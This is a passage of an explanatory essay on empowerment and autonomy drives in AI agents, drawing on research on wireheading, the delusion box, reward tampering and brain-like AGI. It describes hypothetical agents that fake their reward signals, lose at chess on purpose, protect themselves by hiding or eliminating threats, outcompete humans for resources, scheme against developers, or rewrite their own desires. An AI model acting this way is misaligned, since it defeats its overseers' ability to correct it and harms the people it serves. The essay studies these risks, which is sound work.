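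| Room, with one press required | Control over the lights | Control over what she sees | Her estimate from past presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button works its own light | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| All buttons work the same light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Dead buttons, and goggles that show a matching light | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead buttons, and lights programmed from a perfect prediction | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

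An agent that maximised empowerment at its sensors would not object to the goggles, even if it knew exactly how they worked, but it would object to the programmed lights once it learned about them. It might discover the programming by letting a coin toss choose the button, unless whoever programmed the lights had also predicted the toss.

An agent can also underestimate its control. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, because it can predict where each move will take it. If it has no idea where it is, it estimates its empowerment as zero, although it can move exactly as before.

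### Agents that dig, climb and build bridges

Salge and colleagues tested the effect of such a goal on an agent in a simulated world of blocks inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Before each turn, for each action the agent could take next, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted how many different places the agent ended up in. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

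The first world was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. Salge and colleagues gave the agent three different bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase. In a typical run, its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700. A flying agent had no use for the earth and destroyed much of it.

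An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was. If it had dug a hole, it could not have got out. But its count still included the places it could have reached by digging, so it kept a high score for options it never used. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, that counts only places from which the agent could return.

In another world, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from a larger area. Almost every agent immediately built a bridge. The agent was not programmed to cross the lava or to avoid dying. But an agent that touched lava could no longer move, so its empowerment fell to zero, and that was enough to make it avoid lava. When the researchers let the lava spread, no agent died in about 50 runs. Some agents dug caves, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. The most common solution was to stand on an island, sometimes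 only one block wide, where the agent often did nothing more.

These agents changed their world in useful ways, but they could not fake the evidence of their control. The researchers gave them an exact model of the world, and nothing they built could alter their location readings. The 3 × 3 × 8 world contains 72 places, so no agent in it could have more than log₂ 72, or about 6.2, bits of control. If an agent could make a dial that set its location sensor to any of 1,000 values, the dial would give it almost 10 bits by the same measure. The agent would then have a better reason to make the dial than to build any staircase.

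### Children and adults choose a machine

Empowerment requires results that vary and that the agent can control. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are sensitive to this combination. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine produced a star that matched the slot's size, another always produced the same size, and the third produced sizes at random.

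Someone choosing one of the three slots has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of empowerment with the matching machine. She has none with either of the others, because what comes out does not depend on the slot she chooses. After watching 27 stars come out, participants had to make things the machines had not made before. To make an extra-small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children used the right slot on the matching machine, while Yiu and colleagues expected 33% from guessing.

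Participants also chose a machine to keep. When they were going to "work to make new things", 75% of adults and 49% of children kept the matching machine. Only about 7% of adults kept the random one (the paper gives 66.7%, evidently a misprint). When the machine was for play, 59% of adults still kept the matching machine, but children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, with 31% keeping the matching one.

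A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. The first let people control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the second did the reverse. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the first machine. To make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the second.

Yiu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people seek empowerment. The results do show that people, including many young children, can tell which machine gives them control over what. But anyone whose job is to make new things has a practical reason to want a machine that does what she intends. The two machines in the second study offered the same number of bits, so the choice between them depended on what people had to make. The question about play better tests whether people like control for its own sake. Only the adults clearly preferred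 the matching machine for play, and nobody had to give anything up to choose it.

Yiu and colleagues also give engineers a reason to reward empowerment and not just novelty. A program that looks for surprising information may get stuck watching television static, which is always new but contains nothing to learn. An agent that maximises empowerment would ignore the static because the agent's actions don't affect it. However, the agent could still get stuck on a television with a remote control and a million channels.

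### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analysed a device that works like a perfect version of that television. They call it a delusion box, and it sits between the world and the agent's senses:

1. The agent chooses an action and also writes a short program for the box.
2. The world responds to the action and sends back an observation.
3. The box runs the program on the observation and passes the result to the agent.

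At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can instruct it to show anything, including evidence of complete success. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use it.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be how likely it thinks it is that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume that the agent gets full reward in a world without a box. The first amount is larger once

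P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Since the agent can become more confident by exploring, a successful agent will still use the box, but later than an unsuccessful one.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a particular goal as soon as possible, but its only measure of success is what it observes. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If actually reaching it takes ten steps and faking the observations with the box takes two, the agent will try to use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 250 chance to the box existing.

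The prediction-seeking agent gets its reward for predicting its next observation correctly. It sets the box to show something simple, which blocks out the real world, where it would make mistakes. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as it can about its environment, avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has set up itself.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. The results apply to idealised agents that no real computer could run, and the agents must already know enough about their world to suspect that a box exists.

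An agent that sought either felt control or empowerment would also have reason to use the box, though neither is among the four goals. Felt control may come from a match between what the brain predicts after an action and what it then senses. If so, an agent that maximises it is much like the prediction-seeking agent, except that it also has to act. It could press a button once a second and set the box to show a flash after each press.

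With a delusion box, an agent that maximises empowerment can produce every observation its sensors can register, so its empowerment at the sensors is as high as possible. Because empowerment measures what the agent could do, the agent only has to keep the box within reach, without ever switching it on.

An agent with a perfect fake may still be dangerous, because it can have reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that gets no reward. The box provides full reward for as long as the agent keeps its program, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might look for somewhere safe before using the box, and might make itself safe by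 hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Judging a future by its signal or by what matters now

The agents that use the delusion box have goals defined by what they will observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent instead learn a model of the world from its observations and judge the state of that model. For example, he is content because he believes his dogs are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see or hear them. A film of happy dogs would not reassure him if he thought his own were ill.

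Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two formulas. An agent that maximises its signal values an action like this:

value of action = Σ P(s | action) × P(r | s) × r

It considers every future state s that the action might lead to and every reward signal r that it might receive there, and adds up the signals weighted by their probability. An agent that plans by its present values uses a different sum:

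value of action = Σ P(s | action) × u(s)

Here u(s) is how good the agent now considers state s to be. The formula doesn't include the signal the agent would receive in that state.

Suppose an AI has to choose between a workshop and a simulator. In the workshop it can make real things, but its control signal will average 0.8 because tools sometimes slip. In the simulator its control signal will be a constant 1, but it will affect nothing outside. An agent that maximises the signal chooses the simulator, while one that values influence itself chooses the workshop, even if it predicts a higher signal in the simulator, because its model of the world shows that it would have no influence there.

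Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give you wonderful delusions while making you useless to the real world. They think a reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with values about the world would not.

An agent that plans by its present values can still choose faked evidence if it values the evidence itself. Everitt and Hutter construct such an agent, whose utility u(s) is the reward reading in state s, including any effect of tampering with the sensor. They prove that an agent has no direct reason to deceive itself if its values depend only on the part of the world outside the tampered signal. A person who wants above all to feel in control is like the agent that values its reward reading. She could understand the simulator completely and still enter it without making a mistake by her own values.

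Control can be faked either by giving the agent's existing trigger false evidence, as the goggles do, or by changing the trigger itself, for example so that it signals full control while the agent sits still. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. The drug would change his motives so that he no longer cared about his health or his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about today.

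In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend the same principle for reinforcement learning and call it "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). The agent judges every future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from changing that function. But if that function scores only sensations, false sensations will still score well.

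| What the agent maximises | Goggles that fool its present trigger | A change that makes the trigger fire constantly |
|---|---|---|
| The control signal it will receive | Accepts | Accepts |
| Future sensations, as its present trigger would judge them | Accepts | Refuses |
| Its influence on the world, according to its own model | Refuses | Refuses |

If an AI refused to let anyone alter its autonomy drive, that would not be enough to show that it wanted real influence. As the middle row shows, the AI might be protecting a trigger that a convincing display would satisfy.

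Dewey had pointed out in 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents would rearrange their surroundings to get reward whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted. Hibbard demonstrates his remedy with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The remedy also requires the designer to describe in advance something that the agent will later recognise in its own model. A designer may be able to do this for dogs, but influence is a relation between the agent's actions and everything else, and the designer might not be able to find it in the model a large neural network had learned.

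An agent that values influence, like the people who paid for influence they didn't have, can still be fooled if its model of the world is wrong. Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, and adds that an agent with a bad one will have simpler problems than self-deception, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Losing at chess on purpose

So far the agent has known what it values. More realistically, it has to work that out from its rewards, as a child does. Dewey proposed that an agent should treat its true goal as unknown and learn about it from experience. The danger is that such an agent could tamper with the evidence about its goal.

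Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that is uncertain whether it should avoid losing. It assigns a 2/3 probability to a loss being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth +1. A neutral position is always worth 0. If the program does not falsify its own evidence, the expected value of losing is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position.

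But suppose the program can lose and also fix its reward sensor at +1. It will then see a reward of +1 after a loss and conclude that losing was the goal all along, since it takes that reward to be impossible otherwise. It can predict that it will believe this and value the loss at 1, so it loses on purpose. Similarly, an AI unsure whether its control signal stood for changing the world or for watching lights flash could arrange to receive the signal while it watched the lights.

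To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterwards match the rewards that its beliefs about the goal would predict. Under the chess program's beliefs, a loss has a 1/3 probability of earning a reward of +1. Tampering would make observing +1 certain, so the rule forbids it.

They tested this in a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward signal. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that reported the highest possible reward whatever happened. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an undistorted signal. The simulation mainly confirms the algebra. The theory covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and it assumes that the agent's beliefs about rewards agree with its beliefs about the goal whenever the signal is undistorted.

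It also has a gap that Everitt and Hutter acknowledge. If one of the possible goals is "make the reward signal as high as possible", that goal will fit every reward the agent observes, with or without tampering.

### When no observation can settle the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, build a general argument on this gap. If we send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleases us, the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that we were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and they write that "no observation can refute that".

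Suppose an AI with an autonomy drive operates the locks on a canal. Each time it opens a gate and the water moves, it receives a strong control signal. After a thousand gates, it could conclude either that its goal is to move the water or that its goal is to receive the signal. Opening another thousand gates won't help it decide between them, because both explanations predict the same signals.

The two explanations imply different outcomes only if the AI produces the signal without moving any water. In that case, the AI has succeeded according to the second explanation and failed according to the first, but it will receive no evidence of failure because it has replaced the only signal that could have provided it. An AI that gave the second explanation a reasonable chance of being true would have an incentive to produce the signal directly.

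This could be dangerous for everyone else. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Presumably it could always use more energy to make its signal a little more secure.

In the paper's published abstract, too, Cohen and colleagues claim only that an agent will meet this ambiguity "given a few assumptions". At several points in the argument, an agent might be an exception to their conclusion.

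If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the agent's choice between them must depend on its starting assumptions. A learner that began with a strong expectation that goals concern things outside its own head might never seriously consider the signal as a goal. People face the same ambiguity. Among boys whose parents praise them for tidying their rooms, some conclude that the point is a tidy room and others that the point is praise. Observations alone don't determine which conclusion they reach, but that is no reason to expect every clever child to end up caring only about praise.

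The agent also has to treat its reward as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know. The reward could instead strengthen whatever the agent was thinking and doing when the reward arrived, without the agent ever considering what it was for. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes this objection among its topics, framed as the question of whether reward is really what such systems optimise.

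Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only the near future, so it has little reason to invest in taking over its signal. An imitator copies what people do, so at a canal it would mostly open the gates, as human operators do. Other designs make the agent cautious about unfamiliar plans or have it infer goals from human behaviour. Cohen asks whether researchers can build advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions, so he evidently doesn't think the outcome is inevitable.

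Timing could also matter. If the canal AI came to care about moving water before it was clever enough to fake the signal, it might see the experiment much as Hibbard sees methamphetamine. It would not need to find out what the signal was for, and it could expect that trying the fake might make it care less about the water.

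## What a brain-like AGI with the copied drive would come to want

The canal AI might come to care about the water or about its control signal, depending on how it learned from its rewards and what its developers had copied. People who agree on much else about the brain disagree about what the developers would have copied.

### One drive for control or many small ones

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argues that humans have a general drive for empowerment. He thinks evolution could not have made people plan directly for reproduction, because reproduction comes roughly 100 billion steps of neural activity after birth. Control helps with almost any later goal, so evolution could give people a drive for control instead. He derives the desires for knowledge, status and even fun from this drive. His main exceptions are sexual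 attraction, and love and altruism toward family and allies.

Byrnes disagrees in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. In one reply, Cannell argues that a baby needs only one drive to learn both to move her arm and to handle her father. On his account, her arm's position and her father's beliefs both affect what happens to her, and the same signal rewards her for learning to influence either.

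Byrnes's main objection is that a baby cannot realistically work out which actions will lead to empowerment. The number of possible action sequences supports his objection if empowerment means control over the long term. A baby who chose among four movements once a second would have about 10³⁶ possible sequences for the next minute alone, and she doesn't yet know what any of them would do. Salge and colleagues' agent managed with a sample of 1,000 sequences at a time, but it had an exact model of its world.

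Byrnes thinks that people instead have many simpler innate drives, which together approximate a drive for empowerment. Fear of heights is one, since falling off a cliff is disempowering. A quick temper can also bring a man influence, because people learn not to cross someone who always takes revenge, even if he has never thought about why his temper helps him. People learn to want other things, such as money, because those things have got them what they wanted before. Byrnes also doubts that the word "empowerment" explains much. Fear of heights approximates a drive for reproductive success just as well, and it is simpler to say that it stops people from falling off cliffs.

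Cannell accepts some of this. His essay says that the exact calculation is infeasible over long periods, and that an agent that can't yet predict the results of its actions must first get to know its body and explore. The remaining dispute is whether the brain uses one general approximation or many special ones. A baby could probably manage a crude general one, such as a reward for any sensation that changes when she moves. The four-month-olds' distress when their action stopped bringing a reward is consistent with that idea, but also with a narrower drive.

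A developer would need to know whether Cannell or Byrnes is right. If Cannell is right, the developer could copy the drive as a single term in the reward function, and that term would reward the AGI for controlling whatever matters, including what people believe. If Byrnes is right, there may be no single autonomy drive to copy, only separate reactions such as a dislike of being held down, a liking for well-timed results, and anger at obstruction. An AGI with only the liking for well-timed results might not mind being locked in a room if it could still get such results there, for example by flipping a light switch.

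### Is control too abstract to reward?

Status is a useful comparison because it also seems too complicated for a simple circuit to recognise. Cannell thinks children learn to seek it. In 2022 Byrnes strongly believed that people have an innate status drive, although he admitted this left open how it works.

His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) connect the desire for prestige to something more specific, which he calls Approval Reward. A person gets this reward when she thinks someone she likes or admires feels good about her. She may end up wanting a professorship, but the circuit that trained her needs only signs of another person's feelings, not a concept of rank. The reward would still be innate, so this adds detail to his earlier view more than it contradicts it.

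In the same notes, Byrnes considers which goals a developer could install in an AGI that would pursue them ruthlessly. He thinks such a goal would have to be simple or concrete, come with an immediate check, or concern people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated goal described in words, such as "what an idealized version of us would want".

Control over one's own life looks like a complicated goal. A woman who changes jobs may not know for years how much difference the decision made, and no circuit could check it on the spot. Real influence is therefore too abstract for an innate drive to target, but a drive could target an internal sign of influence that a trigger can detect. A developer could write a reward term for such a sign, but would then have to hope that the AGI learned from it to want real influence.

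### How a desire gets its object

On Byrnes's account, people and brain-like AGIs can want only things they have a concept of. Someone who has never heard of football can't want to watch it, though she might enjoy a match if she came across one. An AGI with the copied drive would start in the same position, because it would receive reward for control before it had a concept of control.

Its desires would then develop as follows:

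1. The AGI thinks about something and acts.
2. The steering subsystem issues a reward.
3. If the reward is higher than the AGI expected, whatever it is thinking about becomes more attractive. If the reward is lower, the same thoughts become less attractive.

Researchers call the third step credit assignment. Byrnes's earlier post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares it to a demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding the world or what those desires mean. The demon follows rules of thumb, the simplest of which is to credit whatever the agent is thinking about.

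The rule is sometimes wrong. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with flu. The rule also turns means into ends. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he wanted to take it out for its own sake, and did so without knowing why.

This is the kind of learner that might escape Cohen and colleagues' argument, because it never has to infer its goal from its rewards.

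### The locked file

Suppose an AGI with the copied drive does a company's accounts. It needs a locked file of invoices, and a manager has given it the password. It types the password and predicts the file will open. The padlock on the screen turns green and the file opens. The result matches the prediction, so the control signal fires and gives the AGI ten points of reward.

What it learns to want depends on what it is thinking at that moment.

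| Thought that gets the credit | What the AGI comes to want | If a colleague has already unlocked the next file | If the padlock turns green but the file stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have access to this file" | A larger option set | Content | Dissatisfied |
| "I changed this from locked to open" | Causal influence | Disappointed | Dissatisfied |
| "I feel in charge" | Felt control | Disappointed | Content, if the feeling survives |

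If the AGI is looking at the padlock when the signal fires, it may instead come to like green padlocks.

Cannell wants a realistic measure of empowerment to count only what an agent could feasibly do. He points out that anyone with an internet connection could type a fairly short sequence that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but they have no way of working out what it is. Likewise, an AGI could type the password to any locked file, but in practice it has access only if it knows the password or can work it out. An AGI that cared about its options in this sense would value passwords, perhaps including passwords to files it never meant to open.

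A single file would not determine what the AGI wants, because several thoughts are usually active at once and share the credit. The credit can shift between them with later files. Suppose a colleague has already unlocked half the files in the folder. Each time the AGI finds one open and gets no control signal, having access becomes a little less attractive. If this happens often enough, nearly all the credit will go to the thought "I changed this".

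"I changed this" and "I feel in charge" are harder to separate because they nearly always occur together in ordinary office work, as the moving water and the signal did at the canal. To tell them apart, the AGI would need to experience one without the other.

### Why the world has a head start

Even without such experience, Byrnes's account gives some reasons to expect that the credit will go to things in the world. One is that credit may go mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, as his earlier post suggests. The AGI thinks about opening the file before the signal fires and can notice the signal only afterwards.

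Another reason is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but this doesn't make her want the signals. By then the reward no longer surprises her, so her brain doesn't assign the signals any credit for it.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each time the AGI opens a file, its expectation moves halfway from its current value to the ten points it receives. The thought "I changed this" is then worth 5 points after one file, 7.5 after two, and about 9.7 after five. If the AGI discovers that it has a control signal only after the fifth file, only about 0.3 points of surprise remain to make the signal attractive. Psychologists call this effect blocking and have observed it in animal experiments.

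The order in which the AGI learns things therefore matters a great deal. An AGI that had read its own design documents before it opened its first file might think about the signal from the start, which a human baby can't do.

The brain also seems to restrict which thoughts can get credit for which rewards. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they do not easily link the sound with nausea or the taste with a shock. Byrnes suggests that developers could impose a similar restriction by finding the AGI's concept of its reward signal and fixing that concept's appeal at neutral, but he has not worked out how to do this. It might be especially difficult for an autonomy drive. If felt control is a belief, the concept "I am in control" could also be what makes the AGI care about influence, so neutralising it might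 remove both the desire to feel in control and the desire for real influence.

### Wanting the signal, weakly or strongly

Even if most of the credit goes to things in the world, some will probably go to the signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent want more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which makes it willing to do anything for reward. He roughly equates these with the desire to feel good, which almost everyone has but almost no one puts above everything else.

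He thinks a strong drive is easy to avoid, because credit only has to go to something other than reward once. A weak drive is much harder to avoid, because the AGI will sometimes be thinking about its reward when a reward arrives.

A weak drive can still have large effects when it is easy to satisfy. Suppose the accounting AGI values opening a real file at ten points and faking its control signal at three. It will open files while it has them, but when it has nothing else to do at night, it has reason to fake the signal, since three points is better than none.

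Its desires could then change quickly. Byrnes explains this with the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. People become addicted to cocaine by using it. Reading neuroscience papers about a reward evidently doesn't train a person's desires as the reward itself would.

So an AGI could predict that a fake would give it a great deal of reward and still not want the fake. This is an objection to the claim that such agents simply maximise the reward they expect. But it protects the AGI only until it tries faking. Under the simple model's rule, the first fake would raise the value of faking from 3 points to 6.5, and the second to 8.25. Faking would never become worth more per signal than opening files, but the AGI could fake a signal every second. In one experiment, rats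 that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever kept pressing it for as long as 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink.

An AGI that foresaw the change could refuse to try the fake, as Hibbard refuses methamphetamine. But a young AGI that was still trying everything to see what happened might discover it by accident.

### The cookie machine and the secret button

Some people expect a capable learner to end up wanting the signal, whatever it wants at first. Byrnes was drawn to this view himself, and in 2025 he wrote a dialogue about it between a pessimist and an optimist.

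The pessimist imagines a machine that gives you a delicious cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. You would want the cookies without coming to care about clouds, and if you could safely break into the machine and take the cookies, you would never think about clouds again. An AGI might likewise want its reward without caring about the open files that trigger it.

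The optimist replies with a different story about clouds. Somebody has secretly put a device in your brain's reward system, and he activates it by remote control from behind a one-way mirror whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to enjoy looking at wispy clouds. If he then told you about the device, you wouldn't immediately stop enjoying them, and you wouldn't necessarily want to grab the remote control.

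Both stories are plausible, and the pessimist eventually concedes that they end differently because you can see and hold the cookie just before you enjoy it, but you don't know about the button behind the mirror. The cookie therefore gets most of the credit for the pleasure, and the button gets none. An AGI that could watch a person press its reward button would probably come to want the button, while an AGI whose reward came from a hidden process might not come to want that process.

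The autonomy drive falls somewhere between the two stories. Its signal is hidden inside the AGI, but the green padlock is visible and appears just before the signal. If the AGI comes to want the padlock, as with the cookie, it might look for ways to produce green padlocks without opening any files, even if it never wanted the signal itself.

The dialogue also argues that a learner need not want reward itself, even if its desires come to predict its rewards perfectly, as they should with enough experience. This corrects a common argument for the pessimistic side, which infers from perfect prediction that the learner must want reward. A robot rewarded for recharging under certain conditions may simply want to recharge under those conditions. In a familiar setting, it would behave exactly like a robot that wanted reward. The two would behave differently only in a new setting where they could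 get the reward without recharging.

### When influence and the signal come apart

The pessimist has a better argument. If the reward sometimes arrives for the wrong reason during training, a clever learner will notice what actually produces it. An autonomy drive would often give reward for the wrong reason, because its trigger can detect only a sign of influence.

Suppose the AGI acts 100 times. In 80 cases it changes something and sees the result at once, so the signal fires. In another 10 it changes something but never sees the result, such as when it posts a letter, and the signal doesn't fire. In the last 10 it changes nothing, but a well-timed coincidence sets off the signal. The thought "I changed this" therefore matches the signal in 80 cases, while the thought "something happened just after I acted" matches it in all 100. As learning continues, credit should shift towards the second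 thought, and the AGI should come to like well-timed results more than influence.

But the AGI's beliefs at the time matter more than the true count. If a coincidence fools it, it is thinking "I changed this" when the signal fires, and that thought gets the credit. Coincidences weaken its desire for influence only if it recognizes them as they happen. Actions like posting a letter are a more serious problem, because the AGI knows that it has done something but gets no reward for it. I therefore expect the copied drive to produce a desire for influence that the AGI can see, which is not quite the same as a desire for influence or for the feeling of it. In the imagined experiment with two charities and a blank screen, such an AGI might pay nothing extra to have the buttons connected.

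Humans sometimes care about influence they will never see, but other drives may be the reason. A woman who leaves money to a hospital can imagine its patients' gratitude. Byrnes writes in his notes that people find it rewarding to imagine the approval of someone absent, including a cartoon character. An AGI with only the autonomy drive would lack this motivation.

Developers could try to stop the drift by switching off this kind of learning once the AGI wants the right thing, but the notes describe a dilemma. If the learning continues, the AGI will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the reward no longer matches what the developers intended. If the learning stops, the AGI's concepts will still change as it learns more about the world, and its old desires may no longer mean what they did. For example, a liking for "I changed this" that formed while the AGI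 worked on invoices could mean something different once it ran ten thousand programs at a time. Byrnes has no solution and points out that the same dilemma would exist in a world without AGI.

Byrnes's dialogue ends with the pessimist more or less winning. He concluded that a brain-like AGI would scheme against its developers if its reward depended only on what they could observe from outside, such as its behaviour and the state of the world. The argument doesn't apply directly to the copied drive, because the drive's trigger would depend partly on what the AGI had predicted. But it suggests that rewarding an AGI for visible control would be a poor way to teach it to care about anything its developers can't observe.

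### Would people plug in?

Humans have presumably long lived with some version of this drive, so their considered preferences are evidence about what it can produce. Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, tests those preferences. A man in the machine could feel that he was writing a great novel while he floated in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain, without knowing it. Nozick thought people would refuse to enter, partly because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them.

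In studies, most people have said that they would not plug in. But someone might refuse because she doesn't trust the machine, because her children need her, or because she prefers the life she knows. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the last explanation in a 2010 study. He told people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Many chose to stay, especially if he had told them that in reality they were in prison.

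So attachment to one's present life probably explains some of the refusals. The people who chose to stay may also have cared about more than feelings, since everyone they knew was in the machine and leaving would have ended all their plans. Together, the two versions suggest that people give some weight to both reality and comfort, which is roughly what Byrnes means by a weak wireheading drive.

The experience machine also takes away much more than influence. It replaces a person's friends with illusions and gives her false beliefs. A purer test would leave a woman with her real friends and job, and fake only her influence. Her colleagues would listen to her in meetings and seem to follow her advice, but they would have made every decision the day before, choosing only what they knew she would recommend. I think most people would object to this job if they were told about the arrangement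 beforehand, though they might enjoy it for years if they never found out.

Some people also say they care about things nobody will ever experience. In a survey by Spencer Greenberg, some participants, but not others, counted the existence of beautiful things as a goal in itself, even if those things were deep underground where no conscious being would see them. Byrnes suspects that many people have never thought about the question and form a preference when somebody asks. If he is right, people form some of the desires recorded in surveys about strange machines while answering the questions.

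These are the desires of adults who also have friends, children and a reputation. They show that a creature with human drives can end up wanting more than the feeling of control, but not that the autonomy drive would lead there on its own. People also may not keep preferring reality. The pessimist in Byrnes's notes agrees that individuals don't ruthlessly pursue pleasure today, but suspects that human culture may be moving in that direction over the long run.

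### An AGI that can read and edit its own desires

An AGI could change what it wants more easily than a person can. People can do so only indirectly. Byrnes, for example, can't cry at will, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AGI might be able to find and change the numbers that record how much it likes each concept.

The AGI would decide whether to change its desires based on the desires it already had. If it mainly wanted influence, it could delete its weak liking for the feeling of control to remove a temptation. If it mainly wanted that feeling, it could make the feeling permanent. Small differences in early learning could therefore have large, lasting effects. A person who became slightly too fond of feeling important at age six has many years in which friends and failures may change her, but an AGI could make the same slight preference permanent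 in an afternoon.

Self-knowledge might also undermine some of the concepts its desires had become attached to. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that everyday ideas of agency and empowerment rest on a mistaken picture of free will. People imagine a self whose choices have no cause outside it. When they learn of a cause, such as the hormone an empty stomach releases, they feel a little like puppets. The better an observer can predict a person's actions, the less free those actions seem to the observer.

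Byrnes is concerned with how an AGI would see human beings, but an AGI could apply the same reasoning to itself. If it had learned to want to be the true author of its decisions, it might look through its own code and find no such author. A desire for causal influence would be more likely to survive this discovery, because the AGI's decisions could still affect the world even if earlier events determined them, just as a switch still controls a light even if earlier events determined that somebody would press it.

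The discovery might not change much in practice. Byrnes notes that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, though he knows it doesn't, and that he could work at NASA and still experience the illusion. People who reject free will still resent having someone else order for them in a restaurant. An AGI might likewise keep acting on its intuitions, at least early on. Byrnes expects a more capable one to rely less and less on such intuitions.

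### Seeing through a fake

An AGI could also be much better than people at detecting false control. The boy with the unplugged controller has to notice the cable to find out that he isn't in control, while an AGI could read the log of everything that happened between its keystroke and the green padlock.

Detection would protect an AGI that wanted influence only if its idea of influence was good enough. A mirror, or a command that repeats whatever the agent types, could falsely raise a measure of influence based on the agent's senses, as the goggles did. Cannell would therefore measure the agent's effect on the state of the world. He adds that the agent would then need a realistic model of itself, including the physical route by which its decisions reach the world. Without one, it might still count itself as powerful after somebody had unplugged its output wire.

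A crude trigger would be a problem even for an AGI that was never fooled. Suppose it knows that a padlock is fake, presses the button anyway to test it, and the control signal fires. Because it is thinking about a fake padlock when this happens, it learns to associate the signal with the fake. Every test would make fakes slightly more attractive. Similarly, a person who studies casinos risks becoming drawn to gambling if she has to play the machines.

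### A thousand copies in one office

A brain-like AGI could also copy itself, and it is unclear what an autonomy drive would do then. Suppose the accounting AGI makes 1,000 copies, and one of them opens the locked file. The control signal fires only in that copy. If the copies want to feel in charge, the other 999 have gained nothing. If they want access, they are all satisfied once that copy shares the file. If they want to have changed something, whether the others are satisfied depends on whether they count that copy's action as their own.

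In a related case, Cannell expects two agents with exactly the same long-term goal to each seek power for itself at first, because each has its own view of the world and its own way of acting on it. If they shared the same model of the world and could trust each other completely, they would coordinate almost automatically, like the two halves of a brain. New copies would begin close to that state but move away from it as they did different work, unless they kept sharing what they learned.

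Copies with an autonomy drive may come into conflict even if they share a goal. A thousand accountants who all want the books to balance can divide the work between them, but if each also wants to decide how to balance them, they will argue even if they agree about every number.

By making copies of itself, the AGI could also learn about temptation in a way people can't. It could let one copy fake its control signal for a day and report what happened. The others could read the report without wanting the fake signal, just as Byrnes can read about cocaine without craving it. But if they then merged the copy's memories and desires with their own, they would all come to want the fake signal.

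## What each object implies for power-seeking and for oversight

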